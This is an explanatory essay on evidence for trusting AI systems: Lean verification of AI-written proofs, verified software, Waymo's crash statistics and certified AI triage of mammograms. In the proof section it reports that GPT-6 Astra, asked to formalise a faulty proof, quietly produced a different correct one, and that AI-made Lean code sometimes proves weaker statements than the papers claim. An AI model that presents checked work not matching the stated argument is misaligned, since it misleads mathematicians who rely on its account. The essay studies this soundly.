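The withdrawals are also weak evidence in Lean's favour. Three of the roughly 400 manuscripts without code failed, and none of the roughly 325 with it did, but one mistake caused all three failures, and a day was too short for mathematicians to read much of the rest. The reason to expect fewer errors in the checked results is that the kernel checks types, and a step with the wrong sign would not have the type the next step needs.

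A paper can have Lean code without having a checked proof of its main theorem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues credited 42% of the results with a complete Lean certificate, but noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, a Xena post reported that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, so the code does not establish the conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. The post's author had no reason to expect failures in the rest, but said that nobody had yet done the necessary tests for many of the papers.

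Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* shows how easily descriptions of proofs can become inaccurate. After reading the Xena post, the people who run the site asked the same questions about their own 26 Lean files. They checked whether each file matched the claims on its web page, compiled, used only the axioms listed there, and passed a second kernel. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. A newer release of Lean also broke two files, so even computer-checked proofs may need to be checked again when the software version changes. This is one small site's audit of itself, and it gives no general error rate.

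Even when the formal theorem is the right one and the kernel accepts its proof, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to put this argument into Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factors, and the kernel accepted it.

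Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof from September 2026 that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. One lemma in the written paper controls a function using four more derivatives than the result has, but the closest Lean version needs five. They do not say that the written lemma is false, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma in another proof, because Lean has confirmed only the weaker version. It arises because the AI keeps revising its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel does not compare that proof with the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues therefore want the written papers to go through ordinary peer review.

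In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but regards that belief as basically an appeal to authority, and does not claim to know that OpenAI's results are true without having studied them. That is a good reason to read the proof if the goal is to understand the theorem, but someone who only needs to rely on it can rerun the check with another kernel, which is much better evidence than a referee's reputation.

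For results with complete formal proofs, humans now check the statement and its definitions instead of the whole argument. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers. Those who cannot read Lean will still need help from someone who can, because the AI may have formalised a slightly different theorem.

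### Verified software and jobs without a specification

Programming is the field closest to mathematical proof. A specification states precisely what a program must do. If someone writes it in Lean, "this program meets this specification" becomes a theorem, and a proof of it covers every possible input. Passing 3,000 test cases without a failure is still consistent with a failure rate of one in 1,000. In *Lean*, a March 2026 talk, de Moura (2026) described how a general-purpose AI system had converted zlib, a file-compression library, into Lean and proved the new code correct.

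Compression suits this method because its main requirement is short: decompressing a compressed file must give back the original. But a program that left every file unchanged would also meet that requirement, so the specification must include others, such as the format of the compressed file. The kernel does not detect requirements missing from the specification.

Security needs a longer specification because a proof that messages stay private has to include assumptions about what an attacker can do. The proof doesn't cover attacks outside those assumptions. De Moura told an audience that the messaging service Signal and two partners had announced a project in April 2026 to verify Signal's protocol and the code that implements it.

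Ordinary software often has no complete specification to start from. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes building a standard demonstration website entirely in Lean. The developer used the official test suites to define what the site had to do, and proved only a few properties. The developer concludes that such an app can be partly correct by construction.

Many jobs have no formal specification. To prove that an AI summary of a police report is fair, someone would have to define relevance and emphasis for every possible report, and officers who disagreed about a summary would probably disagree about the definition too. With a mammogram, doctors know what they mean by cancer, but whether it is present is a fact about the patient's body that no theorem about the pixels can establish. In legal research, experts must grade the answers.

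Proof can still cover part of such a job. A pharmacy could use software proven never to pass on a dose above the maximum listed in a table, whatever the AI reads from the prescription. This would be the kind of simple guard Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and the proof would remain valid when the supplier replaced the model. The software would not catch a wrong dose below the maximum or a mistake in the table, so a pharmacist would still have to check for those.

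## Driverless cars and the counting of miles

Much of the evidence about driverless cars comes from counting what happens on the road, because a computer can't confirm in advance that a car will handle a street safely, the way it can check every step of a proof. The largest public record belongs to Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now carries passengers in several US cities with nobody in the driver's seat. According to its published safety data, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

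In earlier tests, a trained driver sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. Removing that driver ended human checks on almost everything the car does. Some escalation remains, because a car in an unusual situation can request information from a remote worker. Waymo itself decides when a new version of its software is ready to drive alone, using a safety case and its own approval criteria. It later uses the crash record to test those decisions.

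### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Engineers ran into the limits of counting in aviation, where regulators wanted critical systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about one in ten for any one critical system, and each aircraft has many.

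In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test for such a rate. Suppose the limit is one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets it would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. If testers run several copies side by side and stop at the first failure, the expected wait is that time divided by the number of copies, or more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. Even then, a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

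Fixing faults during testing does not shorten the test enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so those that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that nobody can put a limit on how much harm a bad repair might do.

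Testing takes less time when a system receives few inputs and testers can run it much faster than real time. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a system that gets one input a day would need about 16 months of testing at ten inputs a second, provided that someone could judge the answers that quickly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had since made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the simulator, and about the rules for deciding whether the system behaved correctly, then become the main limit on confidence. Littlewood and Strigini also said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on the reliability engineers can show, because that limit varies with the system and the evidence.

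Their 1993 paper shows how little a clean run adds to what people already believe. Take an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for at least another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give the system an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about one chance in 1,000 of running another million. To give it an even chance of running a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours. Any greater confidence after a short test must come from something other than the test.

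### 275 million miles without a death

Human drivers set a lower standard than aircraft do, but it is still hard to test against. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

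The calculation applies the 3/n rule, with each mile as an independent trial. Setting the upper 95% confidence limit equal to the human death rate gives the distance that a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is no more dangerous than human drivers:

n ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

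A test with no failures requires the fewest miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed when failures do occur, and did the same for injuries and for crashes of all kinds. The last row of the table shows how far a fleet that really is 20% safer would need to drive to have an 80% chance of passing the test.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
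|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a company can learn a good deal about its cars' injury rate while it is still unsure of their death rate. The death rate for human drivers also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that is as safe as human drivers now may be less safe than they are in the future.

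Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, objected on a mailing list in December 2025 that 100 cars is an absurdly small fleet. If 100,000 cars drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could show before anyone allowed mass use, not whether a large fleet had proved safe in hindsight. Aviation regulators face the same difficulty. They can see that most types of airliner have had few accidents, but they must decide whether a new type will be one of the rare ones with a defect that kills many passengers before engineers find it. A large fleet can drive the required miles, but doing so exposes the public to the risk that the test was meant to measure.

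### What engineers know before the first mile

Companies know something about a car before they put it on the road. Engineers run simulations, and they can add simple safety systems, such as one that stops the car, and verify them by conventional methods. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) worked out how many miles of test driving such knowledge can replace.

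Suppose the engineers are 90% sure, before any road test, that their car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver. Zhao and colleagues ask for no further detail about these beliefs and assume the worst about the remaining 10%. Here the worst case is a car only just more dangerous than a human driver, because its extra danger is the hardest to detect.

The odds in favour of the good car start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Over 69 million miles, the good car would almost certainly have no fatal crash, while the bad car would have about a 47% chance of having none. Having no fatal crash is therefore about 2.1 times as likely with the good car, which raises the odds to 19 to 1, so the engineers need 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

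If the engineers are only 10% sure at the start, the odds begin at 1 to 9, and supporting the same claim takes 476 million miles. Deaths also add more to the required mileage under this method than under Kalra and Paddock's simpler calculation. To support a death rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues would require about 79 billion miles, even if the engineers had been 90% sure at the start, compared with about 5 billion under the simpler calculation.

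The initial 90% therefore replaces about 206 million miles of driving, and no amount of safe driving in the example can support a claim stronger than the engineers' original goal. The 90% needs to be justified, and Zhao and colleagues would base it on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that software engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two products are. In 2025, Strigini argued that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving still depends heavily on confidence before it.

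Companies can't avoid this by extrapolating from how often human drivers take over from the system during tests. Zhao and colleagues think such forecasts help with planning but should not support safety decisions.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo's driverless cars had about 180 crashes with injuries over 271.3 million miles, according to the company's own analysis, which Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Using a benchmark for human driving, Waymo estimates that people would have had roughly 1,020 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, so its cars had 82% fewer. It also estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about three for its cars.

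Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the areas where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the comparison covers, which exclude freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary within a city. Police do not hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, by a national estimate, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to account for them. They count Waymo's crashes even when another driver was at fault.

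Waymo's rate of injury crashes is lower than the human rate with or without the allowance for unreported crashes. With the allowance, the human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 82% lower. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would be 74% lower. For crashes in which an airbag went off, the researchers make no such allowance, and Waymo's rate is again 82% lower. The airbag figure also helps address the concern that driverless cars have fewer injuries partly because they often travel empty. Airbags in a Waymo car go off whether or not anyone is inside.

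In the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo applied the method to the first 56.7 million miles. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and handled unreported crashes differently from Waymo. Companies had to report even trivial bumps during those years, so they read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They left out the crashes that such a person would not have reported and compared the rest with police records for human drivers.

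On this measure Waymo had 68% fewer crashes, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The two methods agree closely on injuries, which is good evidence that the benefit is real. The results varied by city, though. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 3% higher, though the Austin figure depends on two crashes. Teoh and colleagues had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, because no national rule requires companies to report it.

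The average human crash rate includes crashes by drunk and distracted drivers, so a driverless car with a lower rate may still drive less safely than a careful, sober person. IIHS president David Harkey described Waymo's cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS, 2026).

The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the reports they studied. Human drivers on the same kinds of road were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as they are would have had about 1.1 over 50 million miles, and a one-in-three chance of having none. (Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 is lower because it counts people killed, on all roads, where this figure counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.)

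Over 271.3 million miles, the same human rate would lead to about six fatal crashes. Waymo has reported more miles than any other company, but it does not publish a separate count of deaths and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. The conclusion about deaths depends on how many of its roughly three crashes in the category of serious injury or worse were fatal. If none were, the record would be fairly strong evidence of a lower death rate. If all three were, a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time.

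### What the average did not show

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, according to Fortune, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

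The freeway incidents would not have changed the 82% because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. It also counts only crashes, so a car that drives into a closed road without hitting anything is not counted as a failure. Waymo says its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a separate analysis, but it plans to publish one later. Teoh and colleagues also left out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' crashes happened, and warned that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate.

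Miles are also the wrong unit for this kind of failure, because a long record of ordinary driving can contain very little evidence about an unusual situation. A car can enter a closed road only when it comes to one, so the evidence depends on how many closures the fleet has met. If the fleet has met 300 closures and entered none, the upper 95% confidence limit on the probability of entering one is 1% per closure, whether the cars drove one million miles in total or 50 million.

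The kind of failure matters as well as the number. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that watches a car's planned movements and decides whether to step in. The monitor can fail by stepping in when it should not or by not stepping in when it should. If the log does not distinguish these failures, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to use the log cautiously.

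The log is also hard to compile. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, analysts can't tell from the safe outcome whether braking was necessary, so they must reconstruct what the car would have done without the monitor. To do this, they rely on a model of how other road users would have reacted, and that model may be wrong.

The November events fit what supporters of use-by-use certification expect. Waymo's system did well on the streets covered by the evidence and had trouble on another type of road. California also treated the road types separately, removing freeways from the operating domain but keeping city streets. Sceptics can reply that Waymo's software is purpose-built for driving, and that they never doubted such systems could earn trust in a limited domain. The case provides little evidence about whether a general-purpose model could do the same.

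### New roads and new software

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that engineers could not predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because they had no way to measure how much harder the new environment was. Zhao and colleagues offer a partial solution. They imagine a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to support the claim in the earlier example. The company now wants to make the same claim about a second city.

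If the engineers are certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, they can transfer the whole record and need no new miles. If they are 99% sure, they need about 19 million miles without a death in the second city. If they are 80% sure, they need about 170 million, far more than the first city required.

This last result follows from the doubt that remains about the second city. The engineers were 90% sure that the car met a very strict goal in the first city, but they are only 80% sure that it is no worse in the second, and the remaining doubt is large enough to outweigh much of the earlier record. More driving in the first city does not remove that doubt. Beyond a certain point, it even raises the number of miles needed in the second, because a perfect record in the first city could mean that the city was unusually easy.

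Moving from city streets to freeways is a bigger change than moving between two similar cities. Traffic is faster, and a closure may look quite different. It is hard to see how engineers could be 99% sure in advance that their car would be no more dangerous there. They would need to gather evidence on freeways while limiting the harm from any mistake. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to do this in stages, with a company starting with little exposure and expanding as safe driving accumulates.

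New software raises the same problem. Zhao and colleagues use the same mathematics for a car that receives an update as for one that moves to a new city, so showing with 99% confidence that the new version is no worse would again require 19 million miles of driving. Waymo's published figures combine all the software and hardware versions it has used without a driver. The company says this is normal in vehicle safety research, where analysts often group several manufacturers' versions of a technology, and that smaller groups give less certain results. Pooled figures are a reasonable measure of how Waymo's service has affected road safety so far, but they are weaker evidence about a new version, which may be better than the average or may contain a new fault.

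This matters more for rarer failures. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. Suppose they drive 4 million, and the whole fleet switches to a new software version on the same day. Within a week, the company would probably have enough data to show with 95% confidence that the injury crash rate was still below the human benchmark. For crashes with serious injuries, it would need about 14 million miles without one, which would take three and a half weeks. For fatal crashes, it would need about 136 million miles without one, which would take eight months, and by then it would probably have changed the software again.

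A large fleet can therefore provide up-to-date evidence about common failures, but the evidence about the rarest ones always comes partly from older versions. Salako and Muhammad's example illustrates a stricter count, covering 50,000 decisions by one version of a monitor in one set of conditions, such as dry urban roads in daylight within a narrow band of speeds. An assessor who counted this way would know exactly which software and road conditions the result applied to, but would have far fewer cases for each combination.

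## Mammograms cleared without a radiologist

When a breast screening programme misses a cancer, the woman gets a normal result, and it may be two years or more before anyone learns that the result was wrong. Evidence about missed cancers therefore builds up slowly, even in programmes that screen hundreds of thousands of women. By contrast, the owner of a driverless car usually knows about a collision the same day.

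On 2 September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a European certificate that lets its AI system report some screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97% are normal, according to Vara. Radiologists are scarce, and several countries are extending screening to more age groups, so the programmes have a strong reason to reduce the number of readings.

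### What the certificate allows

The press release, reproduced in full in VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), calls the use "autonomous triage" in organised population screening. The system alone reports the examinations it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that the certificate does not cover women who see a doctor about symptoms. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the product is in Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk.

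Neither Vara's announcement nor a longer post by its chief executive, Jonas Muff, gives the share of examinations that the system may clear, the rate of missed cancers that the assessors accepted, or the software version they assessed. Vara has not named the notified body, the organisation that assessed the device. It cites PRAIM, a large German study of its system, as an important part of the evidence. Outsiders can therefore see an outline of the operating envelope and some of the evidence, but no definition of failure, which Pan and colleagues also require of a reliability claim.

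Vara credits the certificate largely to a monitoring system called ATMON. It sets each site's operating point, which determines how readily the AI calls an examination normal. It then tracks changes in the mammography machines, daily performance signals, and the rates at which the site detects cancer and recalls women for further tests. If these move outside set limits, radiologists go back to reading every examination at that site. Dodge's factory plan also returned to full inspection, but in response to a defect that an inspector could see at once.

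### Earlier certificates

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which reads photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease in primary care, with no clinician interpreting the result. The Next Web describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Its errors are easier to measure than those in mammogram screening because an eye specialist can examine the same patients soon afterwards, so evaluators don't have to wait years to learn which negative results were wrong.

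Europe had already approved a system that writes reports for normal chest X-rays. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, looks for 75 abnormalities, writes the report if it finds none, and otherwise sends the image to a radiologist, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*.

Vara's system reached autonomy in steps. It first helped radiologists read mammograms. In October 2025 it received a certificate to act as an independent second reader, replacing one of the two radiologists, and Vara said PRAIM had made that approval possible. Eleven months later the company cited the same study to support replacing both radiologists for some women.

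### What PRAIM tested

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared double reading with and without Vara's AI system at 12 German sites. In the study, 119 radiologists read mammograms from 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 between July 2021 and February 2023. Vara paid for the study, and its chief technology officer, Stefan Bunk, co-wrote the paper.

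The system tagged as "normal" the examinations it found least suspicious. It also had a safety net, which showed a warning and marked an area of the image when a radiologist was about to clear an examination that the system rated highly suspicious. The radiologist could accept or reject the warning. Two radiologists still read every examination, including those tagged "normal".

Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI, compared with 38.3 without it. They diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting a warning from the safety net.

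These figures depend heavily on a statistical adjustment, because nobody assigned the women to groups at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination. Some used it to read the examinations tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software lacked a zoom feature that helps with suspicious cases. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They gave the most weight to examinations that were equally likely to end up in either group. Before the adjustment, the detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the AI group had more recalls, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4.

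The researchers also ran a check in which the AI should have made no difference, and the adjusted method gave a difference of only 0.8%. That is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could not rule out a bias large enough to explain much of the increase.

PRAIM tested the removal of radiologists only in a simulation. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if nobody had read the examinations that the AI tagged normal, which made up 56.7% of the total. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, and recalls were 15.0% lower.

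This comparison makes removing the radiologist look better than it is, because the AI group's total includes the extra cancers found through the safety net. A programme could use the safety net and still have radiologists read every examination. Compared with that arrangement, leaving the tagged examinations unread would have missed 20 of the AI group's 1,679 cancers, or 1.2%.

There is still a good case for accepting the loss. Radiologists read 154,891 examinations and recalled 1,905 women to find those 20 cancers, or about 95 women for each cancer. Among the other examinations in the AI group, they recalled about six women for each cancer. Skipping the tagged examinations would save roughly 46% of radiologists' reading time, rather than 56.7%, because they spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged examination and 67 seconds on any other.

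The certificate also goes beyond the calculation by allowing a single radiologist to read each remaining examination, whereas Eisemann and colleagues assumed that two would continue to do so. Vara updated the AI models three times during the study, so the results, like Waymo's, combine several versions.

### What MASAI tested

The Swedish trial MASAI provides stronger evidence, but it tested another company's system and reduced human reading by less. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that they randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, and later excluded 19.

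The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas in the images with higher scores.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and their number is a central measure of how well a screening test works. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the results after two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

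| MASAI | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Sensitivity, counting interval cancers as misses, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

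It is unclear how much the extra detection helps patients. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Some of the difference could be chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help the patient. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those does more harm than good. In both studies, AI support increased the detection of cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, from 45 to 68 in MASAI and from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women in PRAIM. A biopsy can confirm that such a cancer is present, but it can't show whether finding it helped the woman.

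### Non-inferiority margins

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse than double reading. Its researchers first had to decide how much worse would be acceptable, a limit called the margin. The new method passes if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

The margin in MASAI was 20%, so the interval cancer rate with AI could be at most 1.2 times the rate without it. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just below 1.2, so AI-supported screening passed. Because there were so few interval cancers, the AI group needed about 11% fewer than the other group to pass, and it had 12% fewer.

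Passing does not prove that the two methods are equally safe. Without AI, there were 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. The trial's results are compatible with a ratio of 1.18, which would mean about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women with AI, but also with about 60 fewer. Finding no significant difference would have been even weaker evidence, because a small enough trial will find none between almost any two methods.

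Researchers choose different margins. In PRAIM the detection rate could be up to 10% lower with AI, which at a rate of 5.7 per 1,000 would have meant 57 fewer cancers found per 100,000 women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, used a 5% margin when comparing the AI's sensitivity and specificity with those of the first human reader. The right margin depends on how many missed cancers people will accept in return for fewer recalls and less work, which no statistical rule can determine.

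A randomised trial is also a poor way to detect the harm that removing radiologists would probably do. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers in examinations the AI had tagged normal, about 10 per 100,000 women screened. If all of these became interval cancers instead, an interval cancer rate like Sweden's would rise by about 5.5%. A trial would need about three million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small.

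A study needs far fewer women if radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's verdict, and researchers then count the cancers the AI would have missed. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD largely took this approach, with AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers there as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). Both results met the study's standard for non-inferiority.

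| | Job of the AI | Radiologists reading each examination |
|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Tags normal examinations and warns about suspicious ones | Two; removal calculated afterwards |
| MASAI | Decides between one reader and two, and marks suspicious areas | One or two |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Reads independently | Two; replacement calculated afterwards |
| Vara's certified use | Reports clearly normal examinations | None for those, at least one for the rest |

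A Spanish trial, AITIC, has tested leaving low-risk examinations unread, but neither PRAIM nor MASAI did. This should trouble supporters of use-by-use certification more than it troubles sceptics, because helping a radiologist and replacing one are different uses, even with the same model and images, and the best-known evidence for Vara's certificate comes from helping radiologists. The calculation in PRAIM offers some evidence about replacement, since it concerns the same system and a similar population, but it can't show how radiologists will read the remaining examinations once the easy ones are removed.

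### Cancers that surface later

After a recall, a biopsy usually settles whether the woman has cancer. A woman with a normal result doesn't get a biopsy, so the programme discovers a missed cancer only when she develops symptoms or comes back for her next screening.

The number of errors researchers find therefore depends on how long they follow the women. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, another systematic review, includes studies that counted only cancers found at screening and studies that followed women for a further 12 or 24 months. Between 0.64% and 0.71% of women had cancer in the studies without follow-up, compared with 0.71% to 1.22% in those with it. Stopping at the screening result can make a system look better because it leaves out the cancers that everybody missed.

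PRAIM's published results don't include cancers that surfaced after screening. German double reading found about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If that is still roughly right, about 1,200 cancers will surface later, in addition to the 2,881 that radiologists found in PRAIM. Eisemann and colleagues plan to report on these later cancers after two to three years of follow-up.

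These later cancers have little bearing on the decision about removal, because radiologists had already read those mammograms and passed them. The only additional cancers missed through removal would be those that the AI would clear and a radiologist would catch. PRAIM counted 45 of these directly, in examinations tagged normal, or 1.6% of the cancers found.

But that count is too low if the tag made radiologists less careful. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that a "normal" label may encourage people to go along with the machine. Among tagged examinations, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the group without AI. Chance could explain some of this gap, and so could radiologists' habit of switching software. But if the label explains part of it, radiologists using the AI were already missing cancers they would otherwise have caught. Those cancers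 would show up later as interval cancers, which is a good reason to wait for the follow-up before radiologists stop reading these examinations.

### Why 99.976% can mislead

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 have cancer. An AI system clears half of the examinations and misses 2% of the cancers. The 50,000 women it clears then include 12 with cancer, so its negative predictive value, the percentage of cleared women who are free of cancer, is 99.976%.

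The figure is high mostly because the disease is rare. If the programme cleared half of the women at random, 99.4% of those cleared would be free of cancer and 300 would have it.

| How the programme clears 50,000 women | Cancers among them | Cleared women free of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI that misses 2% of cancers | 12 | 99.976% |
| AI that misses 20% of cancers | 120 | 99.76% |
| Coin toss | 300 | 99.4% |

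The AI in the second row misses ten times as many cancers as the one in the first, yet the percentages differ by only about a fifth of a percentage point. PRAIM's real figures are similarly close. Counting only the cancers that radiologists found, 99.98% of the women with a "normal" tag were free of cancer, compared with 99.4% of all the women in the study.

The share of cancers missed is a better guide, but its sample size includes only the women with cancer. To bring the upper 95% confidence limit down to 2%, a system would have to assess about 150 cancers without clearing any, which would require screening about 25,000 women in the invented programme. PRAIM was easily big enough for this kind of estimate, which is its main strength as evidence for the certificate.

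### Objections from radiologists, and what monitoring can detect

Before PRAIM and MASAI had reported, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the US Food and Drug Administration to hold off on autonomous AI, including systems that identify normal examinations, according to Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. They argued that nobody had research-based criteria for ensuring that such systems work equally well at different sites. Diagnostic Imaging reported that leaders of the two groups also said screening mammography still requires a radiologist's active involvement.

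PRAIM addresses part of the concern about sites, because it covered 12 of them, included machines from five manufacturers, and excluded no groups of women or radiologists. But the good results Google's system had on old images did not carry over automatically to live use. When researchers ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the incoming images differed enough from the earlier ones that they had to reset the system's threshold.

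Muff accepts that even the best model's performance can shift outside a study, and offers ATMON as the remedy. Software can detect some changes quickly. If a site installs a new machine and the AI starts clearing 75% of examinations instead of 57%, staff can see that something is wrong without waiting for a cancer diagnosis.

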